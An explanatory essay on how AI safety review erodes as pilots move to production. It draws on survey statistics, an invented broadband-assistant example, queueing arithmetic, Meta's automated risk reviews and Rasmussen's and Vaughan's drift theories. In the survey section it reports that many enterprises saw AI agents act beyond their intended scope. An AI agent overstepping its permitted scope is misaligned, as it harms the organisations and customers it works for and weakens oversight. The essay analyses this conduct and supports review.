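# How safety review erodes when AI pilots are pushed into production

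## What separates an AI pilot from a production system

Organisations usually adopt an AI system in two stages. The first is a pilot, a limited trial with few users, narrow access and close attention from the team that built the system. If the pilot goes well, the system moves into production, where its full set of users routinely use it for real work on live data. Safety review is the set of checks an organisation makes along the way to find out whether the system works, whom it could harm and what will happen when it fails. Many of these checks matter little for a trial with fifty volunteers but a great deal for a release to everyone, so much of the work has to be done at the time of release.

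Many AI pilots are approaching production at the same time. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025. A quarter said their organisation had moved at least 40% of its AI experiments into production, and 54% expected to reach that level within three to six months. The 25% is a share of organisations, but the headline of The News International's *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026) presented it as a success rate for pilots. A company that had moved 39% of its experiments into production fell outside the 25%, as did one that had moved none.

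The forecast deserves more suspicion than the count, because respondents were predicting the progress of programmes they had a hand in, and people in that position tend to be hopeful. The six months ended around March 2026. That August, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reported on a survey by another consulting firm, McKinsey, in which 44% of respondents said AI was scaling across their enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier. McKinsey's question differs from Deloitte's, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but a rise of six points in a year doesn't look much like a doubling in six months. Companies are moving AI into wider use, but probably more slowly than the people leading that work expect.

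Customer service is one of the busier areas for AI. Bain's *Executive Survey*, which had only 197 responses in the third quarter of 2025, found that 32% of customer-service uses were moving to scale. Among respondents who were disappointed with their AI, in customer service or elsewhere, about a third said it had worked in the pilot but then didn't scale.

### One assistant, before and after release

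In an invented example, a broadband company builds an assistant that reads a customer's question, searches the company's help pages and drafts a reply. Fifty volunteers from the call centre try it for six weeks. Each handles about 20 questions a day, so the assistant writes about 1,000 drafts a day. A volunteer reads every draft before sending it, and two members of the project team reread 100 of them each day. The assistant can read the help pages and a copy of some customer records with the names removed, but it can't change anything.

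Then the company releases the assistant to all 1,000 of its service staff and adds it to the customer chat window on its website. It now handles 40,000 conversations a day, half of them directly with customers. It reads live accounts. It can also change an address, book an engineer and issue a refund of up to £50, which the company added because customers kept asking. These new permissions make it an AI agent, a system built on a language model that uses software tools to take actions over several steps. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40% of respondents from firms with revenues above $1 billion told McKinsey they were scaling agents, up from 27% the year before.

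The two reviewers still read 100 conversations a day. In the pilot that was one in ten, and now it is one in 400. The company would need 80 reviewers to keep the old rate.

A pilot in which reviewers find no serious errors also proves less than it seems to. The reviewers read 3,000 drafts over 30 working days. Suppose they found no serious errors, such as telling a customer that a contract had ended when it hadn't. If *n* random checks find no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence), by a standard statistical rule of thumb. Here that is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. That rate would mean one serious error a day at pilot volume, with a volunteer there to catch it, but 40 a day at production volume, 20 of which would go straight to customers. The rate could be higher still if customers typing for themselves phrase their questions differently from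 call-centre staff, or if the assistant's job has changed since the pilot.

The data also change. Deloitte describes the typical pilot as a small team working for a few months with cleaned-up data in an isolated environment. Production adds security reviews, compliance checks, monitoring, maintenance and connections to existing systems, and a project estimated at three months can take 18. Much of the safety work therefore comes at the same time as the engineering delays.

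Public figures for a real assistant at each stage are rare, but the British government has published them for GOV.UK Chat, which uses official guidance to answer questions. After three internal phases, the team tried it on a dozen users and then on 1,000, according to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). The same agency's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the two public pilots that followed. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web, and staff scored 1,084 of the answers by hand, a little under 5%. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the government's phone app over four weeks, and staff reviewed the answers to half of them (1,338).

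The release opened the tool to every user of that app. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) put the number of registered users at 563,000. The agency didn't announce the release at first. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that more than 7,800 people asked more than 15,000 questions between 26 March and the official launch on 14 May. That is roughly 300 questions a day, three times the rate of the app pilot, so checking half the answers by hand would already have meant 150 checks a day. In one respect this was a smaller jump than the broadband company's, because GOV.UK Chat still only answered questions from published guidance and the agency kept its experiments with agents separate.

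Other teams move to production more gradually by starting with their own employees. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 agents in pilot or production. The interviewed teams released internally first because mistakes did less harm there and someone who could spot them was close by. Employees were the main users of 52% of the surveyed agents, and external customers were the main users of 40%. An internal release can still do damage, since 69% of the agents retrieved confidential data.

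### The review, step by step

Terms vary from one organisation to another, but a full review usually has six steps. For the broadband company's assistant they would look like this:

| Step | What the reviewers start from | What they produce | Who normally does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classification | A description of the users, data and permissions | A risk level, which decides the later steps | Product team, with a risk or compliance office |
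| Evaluation | Test questions with known good answers; pilot drafts | Scores for accuracy and reliability; a list of known failures | Data scientists and experienced service staff |
| Red-teaming | The working assistant, refund tool included | A list of attacks that succeeded, and fixes | Security specialists or outside testers |
| Documentation | Results of the earlier steps | An impact assessment, limits on use, a named owner | Product team, with legal and privacy staff |
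| Approval | The complete file | A signed decision to release, delay or refuse | A manager who answers for the risk |
| Monitoring | Live conversations, complaints, system logs | Alerts, corrections and, if necessary, withdrawal | Operations staff and the product team |

Classification comes first because it determines which later review steps apply. If a system is wrongly classified as low-risk, it skips steps without anyone considering whether it needs them. At Microsoft, employees answer a few factual questions about a planned release, and software directs them to the requirements that apply, according to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). For US federal agencies, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 reserved the strictest requirements for "high-impact" AI, defined as AI whose output serves as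 a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as rights, health or safety.

Evaluation means testing whether an AI system does its task correctly and reliably enough for its intended use. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria, including whether an answer sticks to the official guidance, whether it leaves out a necessary detail and whether the system performs consistently. Software scores each new version against prepared test sets, and subject experts read conversations. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make the system fail or cause harm, to find weaknesses before others do. Civil servants from across government red-teamed GOV.UK Chat early on, and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, did so later.

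There are too few expert red-teamers to test every release separately. Microsoft counted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, and its central red team carried out a little over 100 operations in 2025. The two periods only half overlap, and product teams also run their own tests, but most releases can't have had a separate operation by the central team.

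The central document is often an impact assessment, a written analysis of whom a system could harm, how, and what the organisation will do about it. For high-impact AI, OMB requires agencies to cover the system's purpose and expected benefit, data quality, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, costs, and a schedule for reassessment. A reviewer inside the agency who did not work on the system's development must comment on the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it after seeing those comments.

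Approval works as a gate if the release stops until the stated conditions are met. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, for example, projects rated level 2 or above in an impact assessment must publish a peer review, or a plain-language summary of it, before the system goes into production. Some organisations then release in stages, by hiding the outputs at first (shadow mode) or serving a small share of users (canary release). Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs.

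The pilot's results are not enough to count the first half of the table as done. OMB uses the term "significant modification" for a change to a system, or to the context and scope of its use, that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations and documentation misleading. The broadband company's release fits that description well, because the company tested a drafting aid for trained staff but is releasing a system that gives money to the public.

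### How a step disappears

Review erodes when an organisation loses a step that it had planned or that a rule required. With the broadband company's review, this could happen in six ways:

- The team skips the step. Nobody tries to trick the assistant into issuing refunds, and the release goes ahead.
- The team shortens it. Two weeks of red-teaming become two days, enough to try the well-known attacks and none designed for the refund tool.
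- The team postpones it until after launch. Someone may still write the impact assessment next quarter, but by then customers are living with whatever it turns up.
- The team leaves it to the vendor. The supplier of the language model has tested the model, and the company treats this as a test of the assistant, although the supplier has never seen the help pages or the refund tool.
- An automatic check replaces it. A second language model scores the drafts that experienced staff used to read.
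- Somebody rules it unnecessary. A manager classifies the assistant as a writing aid, which was true during the pilot, and the later steps fall away.

The last three are harder to judge than the first three, because each can be done acceptably. Under the OMB rules, an agency that can't see inside a purchased system may query it and observe the outputs, or give the vendor its own evaluation data to run and get the results, so the agency still chooses the questions. In Pan and colleagues' interviews, every team that used one language model to grade another also had people review some of the output, and that safeguard is lost when a team relies on the automatic grading alone.

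An organization can also skip a required step openly through a waiver, which is a recorded decision by a named official to release or keep using a system without that step. The chief AI officer of a US agency may grant one if meeting the requirement would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid.

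An organisation that never had a review step may face as large a risk as one that dropped it, but the first needs to create the step, while the second needs to find out why it was dropped. It is often unclear from the evidence which of these happened. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 75% evaluated their agents without a fixed set of test tasks, but the teams mostly described such sets as hard to build, and nothing suggests that they had planned them and given up. Some of the leaders Deloitte interviewed were discovering models in production without formal oversight or monitoring, which could be either case. Surveys that find governance lagging behind adoption have the same limitation. Showing erosion requires comparing what the organisation did with its earlier plan or rule.

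Whether a US agency must follow OMB's minimum practices for an AI system depends partly on whether the agency calls it a pilot. OMB exempts pilots that are limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer, though agencies must still let people opt in and out where possible and apply the practices where practicable. A certified pilot without an impact assessment may therefore comply, but the missing assessment becomes a breach once the same system counts as deployed and high-impact. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* defines a pilot as a use "deployed in a limited test or pilot capacity" and an operational system as one that an agency is actively authorising or using to support its work. A pilot that handles real cases can meet both definitions, and agencies have to answer the inventory's questions about testing, impact assessment and independent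 review only for fully deployed high-impact systems.

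## What surveys report about skipped steps

Most of the widely quoted figures on skipped AI safety steps come from surveys, and companies that sell testing, security or governance software paid for most of those surveys. Few of the surveys asked organisations whether they had dropped a step they meant to take. Most asked instead what hinders governance, whether untested code is released, or whether anyone has come across an AI agent that the security team didn't know about. How much the answers show about the erosion of safety review depends on how the question was worded, who answered it and, more often than one would expect, who later reported the result.

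### Speed to market

Gradient Flow, which publishes a technology newsletter, surveyed 351 people about AI governance from 14 February to 29 May 2025. Pacific AI, a healthcare AI governance company, paid for the survey. Participants came through the two companies' newsletters, industry partners and online advertising, and most of the results cover the 316 whose organisations had some interest in generative AI. Asked what held governance back, 45% chose the priority given to speed to market, 34% a lack of budget and 33% a lack of internal knowledge. Among "technical leaders", a group running from engineering managers to top executives, 56% chose speed.

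Those first three percentages add up to 112%, so respondents could evidently pick more than one obstacle. Speed was the top barrier only in the sense that more people picked it than any other. Gradient Flow's conclusion that "nearly half admit to prioritizing speed over safety" doesn't follow, because respondents who picked speed weren't necessarily describing their own behavior. A compliance officer who thinks the sales department is rushing would tick the same box as an engineering director who is rushing.

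The gap between technical leaders and everyone else is more informative. Leaders made up 43% of participants, so if that share held among the 316, only about 37% of the others chose speed. Leaders, who have delivery dates to meet, were more likely to choose it. That fits the idea that pressure to ship weakens review, although a deadline is also easier to blame than one's own priorities.

The survey's monitoring figure is harder to use. Gradient Flow reported that 48% of organisations monitored their production AI for accuracy, drift and misuse, but that only 30% had any generative AI in production. Some respondents may have had older kinds of AI in mind, such as forecasting models. Even so, the other 52% must include many organisations with nothing live to monitor, so it is wrong to assume they all left live systems unmonitored. Gradient Flow also gave conflicting monitoring rates for small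 companies, 9% in its key findings and 29% in its conclusion.

Sixty-one per cent of respondents worked at organisations that were still evaluating or experimenting, so much of what they said about governance concerned a release they hadn't yet made. Pan and colleagues dealt with this problem in their own survey by keeping only the 86 of 306 responses that described agents in pilot or production.

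### Untested code

In the *2026 Quality Transformation Report* from Tricentis, which sells software-testing tools, 60 per cent of respondents said their organisation regularly ships untested code into production. The polling firm Censuswide surveyed 2,501 people in six countries for the report in April 2026, including senior IT decision-makers, investors, and testing and operations staff, all at organisations with at least 150 employees.

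This finding is about code, and an organisation can test its code thoroughly without testing its AI system at all. At the broadband company, for example, a software test can confirm that the assistant's refund tool sends £50 to the right account. The company would need an evaluation to find out whether the assistant offers refunds to people who aren't owed one, and red-teaming to find out whether a customer can talk it into a refund. The pressure to release untested code may well affect AI releases too, since the same managers often set both deadlines, but Tricentis' 60% doesn't measure that.

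In Tricentis' report, 32% gave pressure from leadership as a reason for shipping untested code, and 30% gave having too much code to test. Tricentis treated both as cases of teams knowingly shipping untested code, so neither figure is the total for knowing shipments. People who cite the survey often present the 32% as the share of organisations that knowingly ship untested code. ITPro's *Enterprises are shipping huge volumes of untested AI-generated code* does the same and gives leadership pressure as the main explanation.

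Tricentis' press release, *60% of Global Organizations are Shipping Untested Code* (2026), also changed the description of the 30% from "too much code" to too much *AI-generated* code, and ITPro repeated the change in its headline. Tricentis did not make clear whether the 32% is a share of all respondents or only of the 60% who ship untested code. If it is only of those who ship untested code, it is about 19% of the sample.

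A year earlier, Tricentis (2025) found a total of 63%, and respondents most often blamed accidental slips (40%). A shift from accidental to deliberate skipping would matter here, because a team that knowingly leaves out a test comes closer to eroding a review than one that forgets. But the 2025 survey covered 2,750 people in ten countries, and results vary by country. In 2026 the share shipping untested code ranged from 49% in the UK to 68% in Germany, so a change in the countries surveyed could easily move the total by three points, and perhaps change the reasons too.

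The answers also varied with rank. Among chief executives and heads of technology, 93% believed their testing strategy covered the most critical risks, compared with 70% of testing and operations staff. A survey with more executives will therefore tend to make software look better tested.

### A percentage that changed its subject

Gravitee sells a platform for managing APIs, the connections through which programs exchange data. Its *State of AI Agent Security* report, published in February 2026, is the source of the often-repeated figure of 14.4% for full security approval, but accounts of the report differ on what the 14.4% is a share of.

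- Quinn, in *1.5 Million Enterprise AI Agents At Risk of ‘Going Rogue’*, applied it to development teams, of whom "barely 14%" had full security approval for their new agents.
- The headline of Infonaligy's *Only 14% of AI Agent Deployments Have Full Security Approval* is about deployments, but the text is about technical teams.
- Shadow AI Watch wrote that 14.4% of agents went live with full security and IT approval.
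- Dumbris (2026), in *85.6% of Your Deployed Agents Don't Have Full IT Approval*, took the figure as a share of agents and subtracted it from 100.

Approval rates can differ greatly depending on whether a survey counts teams or agents. Suppose 100 teams have ten agents each, and 14 of the teams have approval for all ten. The share of agents with approval is 14% if the other 86 teams have no approved agents, but 91% if each of those teams has approval for nine.

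Shadow AI Watch included partially approved agents in the remainder, so it isn't a count of unreviewed agents either. The 81% that usually appears beside the 14.4% has a similar problem. Infonaligy described it as the share of technical teams with agents in production, and Shadow AI Watch as the share in "active testing or production". A team running a closed pilot without full approval may not have broken any rule.

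The retellings also differ on who answered the survey. Quinn attributed the results to a poll of 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents in the UK and US, but Shadow AI Watch treated that poll as a separate survey. The 14.4% figure isn't safe to use as a share of agents or of companies until someone quotes the question and identifies the respondents.

CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) sets out how Gravitee reached its estimate of about 1.5 million at-risk agents. By government estimates, 8,250 businesses in the UK and 77,000 in the US have at least 250 employees. Respondents reported an average of 36.9 agents, which across all 85,250 businesses gives about 3.1 million. They said that on average 53% of their agents lacked active monitoring and security, so the estimate is "half of three million".

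That last step again treats an average across companies as an average across agents. If one company monitors none of its ten agents and another monitors all of its 90, the average company leaves 50% unmonitored, but only 10% of the agents are unmonitored. The estimate works only if companies with many agents monitor about the same share of them as companies with few.

### Unknown agents and agents out of bounds

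The survey behind the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) is more relevant to skipped steps than most, because an agent unknown to the security team can't have passed that team's review. The alliance, a non-profit organisation for cloud security, collected 418 online responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

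The 82% is the share of respondents who had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. The alliance's headline used the present tense, which implies that the agents were still unknown, but a security team may have registered an agent soon after finding it.

The alliance also found it contradictory that 68% of respondents were highly confident they could see the agents in their organisation. Some may be overconfident, while others may be confident because they keep finding agents.

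The undiscovered agents most often came from internal automation or scripting (51%) and from language-model platforms, including custom assistants and plugins (47%). Many could have started as one employee's experiment and gradually come into daily use, without a release date that would have prompted a review. In that case, the organisation's review process may have worked well for every project that reached it. The 82% figure doesn't distinguish those agents from ones whose builders knew about the review and avoided it.

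Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees about a later stage, when agents already have access. Cequence Security, which sells protection for applications and agents, sponsored the survey. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) opens with the share of respondents who had known an agent to go beyond its intended scope. TechInformed broke that 65% into 29% who reported a measurable effect on the organisation and 36% who reported a near miss that someone caught before it did material harm.

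So more than half of the 65% had a control that worked, at least on that occasion. An out-of-scope action also doesn't prove that anyone skipped a test, because an agent can pass a careful review and still do something nobody thought to test for. Some of the organisations were only evaluating agents, so part of the 65% could come from pilots, where finding such behaviour is one of the aims.

EMA's figures on stalled pilots, like Gravitee's 14.4%, were restated as shares of something else. According to TechInformed, EMA asked respondents what had happened to *most* of the pilots that didn't reach production. 19% said their organisation had paused them indefinitely, and 12% said it had discontinued or abandoned them. Cequence Security's *94% of Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Aren't Over-Provisioned* reported the combined figure as 31% of all agentic AI pilots. Deloitte's 25% had also been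 changed from a share of organisations to a share of pilots.

### Signs of more checking

The best-known evidence against this erosion is in the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026). The share of organisations with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment rose from 37% in the 2025 edition to 64% in the 2026 edition. That 64% consisted of 40% that reviewed their tools periodically and 24% that assessed them once. About a third of organisations had no such process.

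For its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025), the World Economic Forum asked respondents whether their organisation had a set process for checking that AI tools were secure before it started using them. This is much closer to a release step than anything Gradient Flow or Tricentis asked about. It covers only security, though, so an organisation could answer yes without ever checking whether a tool gives correct answers. Organisations that have a process may also not use it every time, especially in the week before a launch.

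A rise of 27 points is too big to dismiss as chance, but the two editions drew on different samples. The first had 321 qualified participants in September and October 2024, and the second had 804, from 92 countries, between late August and 1 October 2025. If the second sample contained more large organisations, that could explain some of the rise but not all of it. In the 2025 edition, 31% of small organisations had a process, compared with 46% of medium-sized ones and 59% of large ones, so even a sample made up entirely of large organisations would have produced 59%.

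Other differences between the editions could account for some of the increase. The 2025 edition reported a plain yes or no and the 2026 edition two kinds of yes, and people may agree more readily when they have two ways to do so. The 2026 respondents also included 316 chief information security officers, who were being asked about their own work. Even so, the most likely explanation is that more organisations, at least among those that answer such surveys, now have, on paper, a security check for AI tools.

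That group may not be typical. The British government's annual *Cyber security breaches survey*, which asks about AI, selects whom to approach at random instead of relying on volunteers. In the 2025/2026 edition (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2026), conducted between August and December 2025, about 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Only 24% of those had cyber security practices to manage its risks.

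The surveys behind the 24% and 64% figures measured different things. DSIT's figure includes businesses that were only considering AI and had nothing to check yet. Its sample also represents British businesses of all sizes, most of which are tiny, while the Forum heard largely from executives and security specialists. Applying the 64% to the average firm, or the 24% to a multinational about to release an agent, would therefore be misleading.

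Surveys by LangChain, which sells tools for building and testing agents, also show rising figures. In its *State of AI Agents*, 39.8% of respondents mentioned offline evaluation, or running a system on prepared examples away from live users. In the later *State of Agent Engineering*, 52.4% of organisations ran such evaluations. Among respondents with agents in production, 94% had some means of tracing what the agents did. This share is about twice Gradient Flow's 48% for monitoring, but recording an agent's steps is much easier than having somebody check them for errors.

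Some vendors report that security concerns are slowing AI adoption. According to 24x7's *Cybersecurity concerns slow AI agent adoption*, 98% of cybersecurity respondents told Apono, which sells access-management software, that such concerns had slowed deployments, added review steps or narrowed projects. Only the second of these effects means more review. Okta's *AI agent security is now a priority for enterprise buyers* (2026) reports that adoption had slowed for 69% of 150 decision-makers surveyed in January 2026. Mascellino reported that security worries were a major factor in 48.5% of the stalled pilots in EMA's survey.

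Skipped reviews and slow reviews can coexist, even within one company. An official project may wait months for approval while another team connects an agent over a weekend without review. A vendor can market the same product as protection to companies that skip review and as a shortcut to companies that find it too slow.

### Gaps and erosion

A sponsor can influence a survey without inventing anything, by choosing its subject. Token Security helped to write the questions about undiscovered agents. Strata, an identity-management company, financed the survey for Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprises are in time to trust phase* and helped with the questionnaire, and the subject was identity controls for agents. Hardly anyone has a commercial reason to ask how often a product manager cut two weeks of red-teaming to two days. This may be why the surveys contain so much on inventories, permissions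 and monitoring and so little on the review steps that software can't easily supply.

Small changes in wording and sample produce large changes in the result. According to CSO Online, Gravitee asked whether an organisation had "experienced or suspected" an agent-related security or privacy incident in the past 12 months, and 88% said yes. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token Security, 65% reported at least one incident in the past year. The figure was 47% in the alliance's survey for another vendor, Zenity, according to TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls*. Respondents will report more incidents if they can include suspected ones, but these surveys don't show how much of the 41-point range comes from that difference in wording.

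Random sampling would not fix the wording, but it would make the margins of error meaningful. If EMA's 202 respondents were a random sample, its 65% would have a margin of error of about seven points either way. But they answered a vendor-sponsored survey on agent security, and people with an incident to report may have been keener to take part, so the real error could be larger and in the direction of overstating incidents. In the technical report for the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025), DSIT's researchers named online-only methods and partly representative samples as weaknesses of other cyber security surveys.

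Measuring erosion also requires knowing what an organisation did before, and the repeated surveys don't report that for any particular organisation. Suppose that 37 out of 100 companies have a pre-deployment check in the first year. Over the next year, ten of them abandon it under pressure to ship, and 37 others introduce one. The total rises to 64, the same increase that the World Economic Forum reported, although more than a quarter of the companies that started with a check have lost it. To detect that loss, researchers would have to survey the same companies again about the same check. Better still, they would ask each company which steps it had planned for a particular release and which it had finished by launch day.

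One answer in EMA's survey comes closer than the rest to measuring skipped steps, because it covers both a rule and its enforcement. Mascellino reported that 54.5% of organisations required a unique identity for every AI agent and enforced the requirement. Another 32.2% had the same requirement but didn't enforce it consistently, which is about 37% of the organisations with the rule. The figure doesn't distinguish organisations that enforced the rule in a pilot but let enforcement lapse at release from those that never enforced it.

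## How pressure to ship weakens a review

In Gradient Flow's survey, technical leaders were more likely than their colleagues to blame speed to market for holding back AI governance. The survey answer doesn't explain how speed gets in the way, but part of the reason is that those who benefit from a launch rarely bear the harm from a skipped test. The benefit is immediate and credited to a particular team. The harm may never happen, or it may happen a year later and fall on customers or another department.

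Suppose the broadband company's product team is deciding whether to spend two weeks red-teaming the refund tool. (All the numbers are invented.) The assistant will save £15,000 a week once it is live, so the delay costs £30,000. There is a 5% chance that the tool has a flaw the test would find and that would otherwise cost £1 million in fraudulent refunds, compensation and staff time. Skipping the test therefore has an expected cost of £50,000, so the company as a whole should run it. But running it would cost the team £30,000 this quarter, while others would bear most of the £1 million loss. If the team expects to bear a tenth of that loss, skipping the test costs it £5,000 on average and saves it £30,000.

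The team won't easily learn from experience, because nothing goes wrong 95% of the time when it skips such a test. Even if ten teams each skip one, there is a 60% chance that none of them suffers a loss, in which case their managers will see ten early launches and no harm.

Meta judges its product teams partly on how quickly they launch products, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told them that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company doesn't evaluate them mainly on privacy.

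Delay can hurt outsiders too. If the assistant would have helped customers who are now waiting on hold, two weeks of testing that finds nothing leaves them worse off. Nobody seems to have tested the incentive argument by comparing teams with and without launch targets. If both drop as many review steps, the main cause must be something else, quite possibly a shortage of reviewers.

### When reviewers can't keep up

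Reviews can shrink even where everybody wants them done. A standard result from queueing theory gives the average time a release spends in review, including the wait:

average time in review = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

For a review team that can complete ten reviews a month, the formula gives these illustrative figures:

| Releases arriving each month | Average time in review | Average number in review or waiting |
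|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 months | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 months | 4 |
| 9 | 1 month | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 months | 19 |
| 10 or more | No stable average | Keeps growing |

Reviewing a release takes a tenth of a month on average, or about three days. At 9.5 arrivals a month, a release also waits an average of 1.9 months for its review to start. Going from 8 arrivals to 9.5 adds only 19% to the work but quadruples the total time, because the team needs spare capacity to catch up after a busy week and now has a quarter as much. At 12 arrivals, the backlog grows by two releases a month, so 24 are waiting after a year.

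The formula assumes that releases arrive at random around a steady average, that review lengths vary at random (following an exponential distribution), and that the team handles one review at a time and never turns any away. Real reviews break some of these assumptions. Waits are shorter if releases arrive evenly and longer if they bunch up before the end of a quarter. Reviewers facing a long queue may also hurry, which shortens the wait but makes the review worse.

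A company with 9.5 arrivals a month and a two-month wait can shorten the wait in four ways. It can add reviewers, which cuts the average time to 0.4 months if capacity rises to 12 a month. It can narrow the scope of each review. If dropping some checks saves a fifth of the work, capacity rises to 12.5 and the average time falls to a third of a month. It can automate half the reviews, which leaves 4.75 a month for people and cuts the average time for those to 0.19 months. Or it can let a quarter of releases bypass review, for an average of about 0.35 months. A manager who tracks only waiting time will see much the same improvement from hiring reviewers as from letting releases through unreviewed.

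*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a real queue of this kind at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed code changes per engineer within twelve months. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes between January 2024 and April 2026. The volume of changes rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as much to do.

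The company added some human review but relied mostly on automation. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human review also became less thorough. The share of changes with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half.

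Waiting times alone would not have revealed the decline in careful review. At the 2025 peak, the slowest tenth of completed changes took at least 66 hours, and that figure had fallen by early 2026. Among changes that received a human review with comments, the equivalent figure was 63 hours before volume rose sharply, peaked at about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The breakdown by He and colleagues shows that the overall delay fell because fewer changes went through careful review. Code review is a narrower task than safety review of an AI system, but both depend on a limited supply of people who can judge the work.

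### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta automated its reviews on a much larger scale. Its staff used to assess the risks of new features and updates before the company released them to billions of users. According to internal documents that Allyn and Bond obtained in 2025, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire about its project and usually receive an "instant decision" from an AI system, listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team itself would then confirm that it had met the requirements. People could still review projects that involved new risks or on which the team wanted more feedback, but the product team would decide whether to request a human review.

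A team that doesn't recognise a new risk won't mention it in the questionnaire, and it decides whether to ask for a human reviewer while trying to meet a launch date. Krieger told Allyn and Bond that some earlier self-assessments at Meta had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

Meta said in its defence that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it was auditing the automated decisions on projects no person had assessed. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought a company that wanted both speed and quality would need more AI, with people checking it. The documents also showed Meta considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. This may be consistent with Meta's defence, since a sensitive area can contain minor decisions,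 but it makes it more important to sort decisions by risk accurately.

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Michel Protti, the chief compliance and privacy officer for products, told staff in a memo that automation was producing "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes" and that some areas needed fewer people (quoted in GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*).

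Job cuts make automation harder to reverse. In the illustrative queue, 9.5 reviews arrive each month, and automating 90% of them leaves about one for people. The company could then cut its staff's capacity from ten reviews a month to two and still finish each in about a month. If an audit later found that the software was missing risks, and people had to take back two reviews a month, about three would arrive each month for a team that could complete two.

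Protti (2026) gave a fuller defence in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and its experts often spent hours collecting information and completing forms before a review could start. AI now fills in much of that paperwork and looks for problems while developers are still writing the code. In most cases, Protti wrote, AI makes a first pass and experts double-check it, with manual processes as "the fallback — not the default".

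Meta has kept the human step and removed some drudgery if experts check each first pass. If they only audit a sample afterwards, most launches go ahead based on the software's output and what the product team reports. Protti didn't say what share of decisions experts check or how often they overturn one, and those two numbers would largely show whether the new review is weaker.

### How shortcuts become normal

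Incentives and queues explain why someone drops a check, but not why the people around them stop noticing that it is gone. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, proposed an explanation based on industrial accidents. He pictured work as movement within a space bounded by financial failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work.

People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of molecules in a gas. Management pushes them to cut costs, and they find easier ways to work. Both pressures move the work away from the limits of what the organisation can afford and how much work people will accept, and towards the limit of what is safe, without anybody deciding to be unsafe.

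Several layers of protection can hide this drift, because when one fails, the others still hold and nobody sees an effect. Rasmussen traced the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge to choices about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers and schedule, which people in different departments had made while trying to do their own work efficiently. The broadband company could get into similar trouble through two decisions that might each be reasonable without the other. Its security team might shorten red-teaming because staff read the assistant's drafts, while its operations manager stops the reading because the assistant has passed red-teaming.

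Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would last, because people adapt to them. He thought safety campaigns worked only while someone kept pushing them. He put more hope in showing people where the boundary is and letting them practise working near it. For the refund tool, that could mean agreeing, before the tests, on how many successful attacks would stop the release.

Evidence against Rasmussen's theory would be a set of organisations whose reviews stayed just as thorough over many releases under constant cost pressure, with no regulator or safety campaign pushing the other way. Researchers would need to record any opposing pressures before looking at the reviews, because otherwise a defender of the theory could cite one afterwards to explain a lack of drift. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduced the drift, but the simulation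 was built from Rasmussen's own assumptions, so it is evidence that the theory is coherent and much weaker evidence that companies behave this way.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how engineers came to accept damage to the O-rings, the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. The damage was unexpected at first. As shuttles kept returning safely, the engineers came to expect it, through a series of small judgments that each seemed reasonable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Rasmussen described people's behaviour moving towards the boundary, and Vaughan's account adds that their idea of what is acceptable moves as well.

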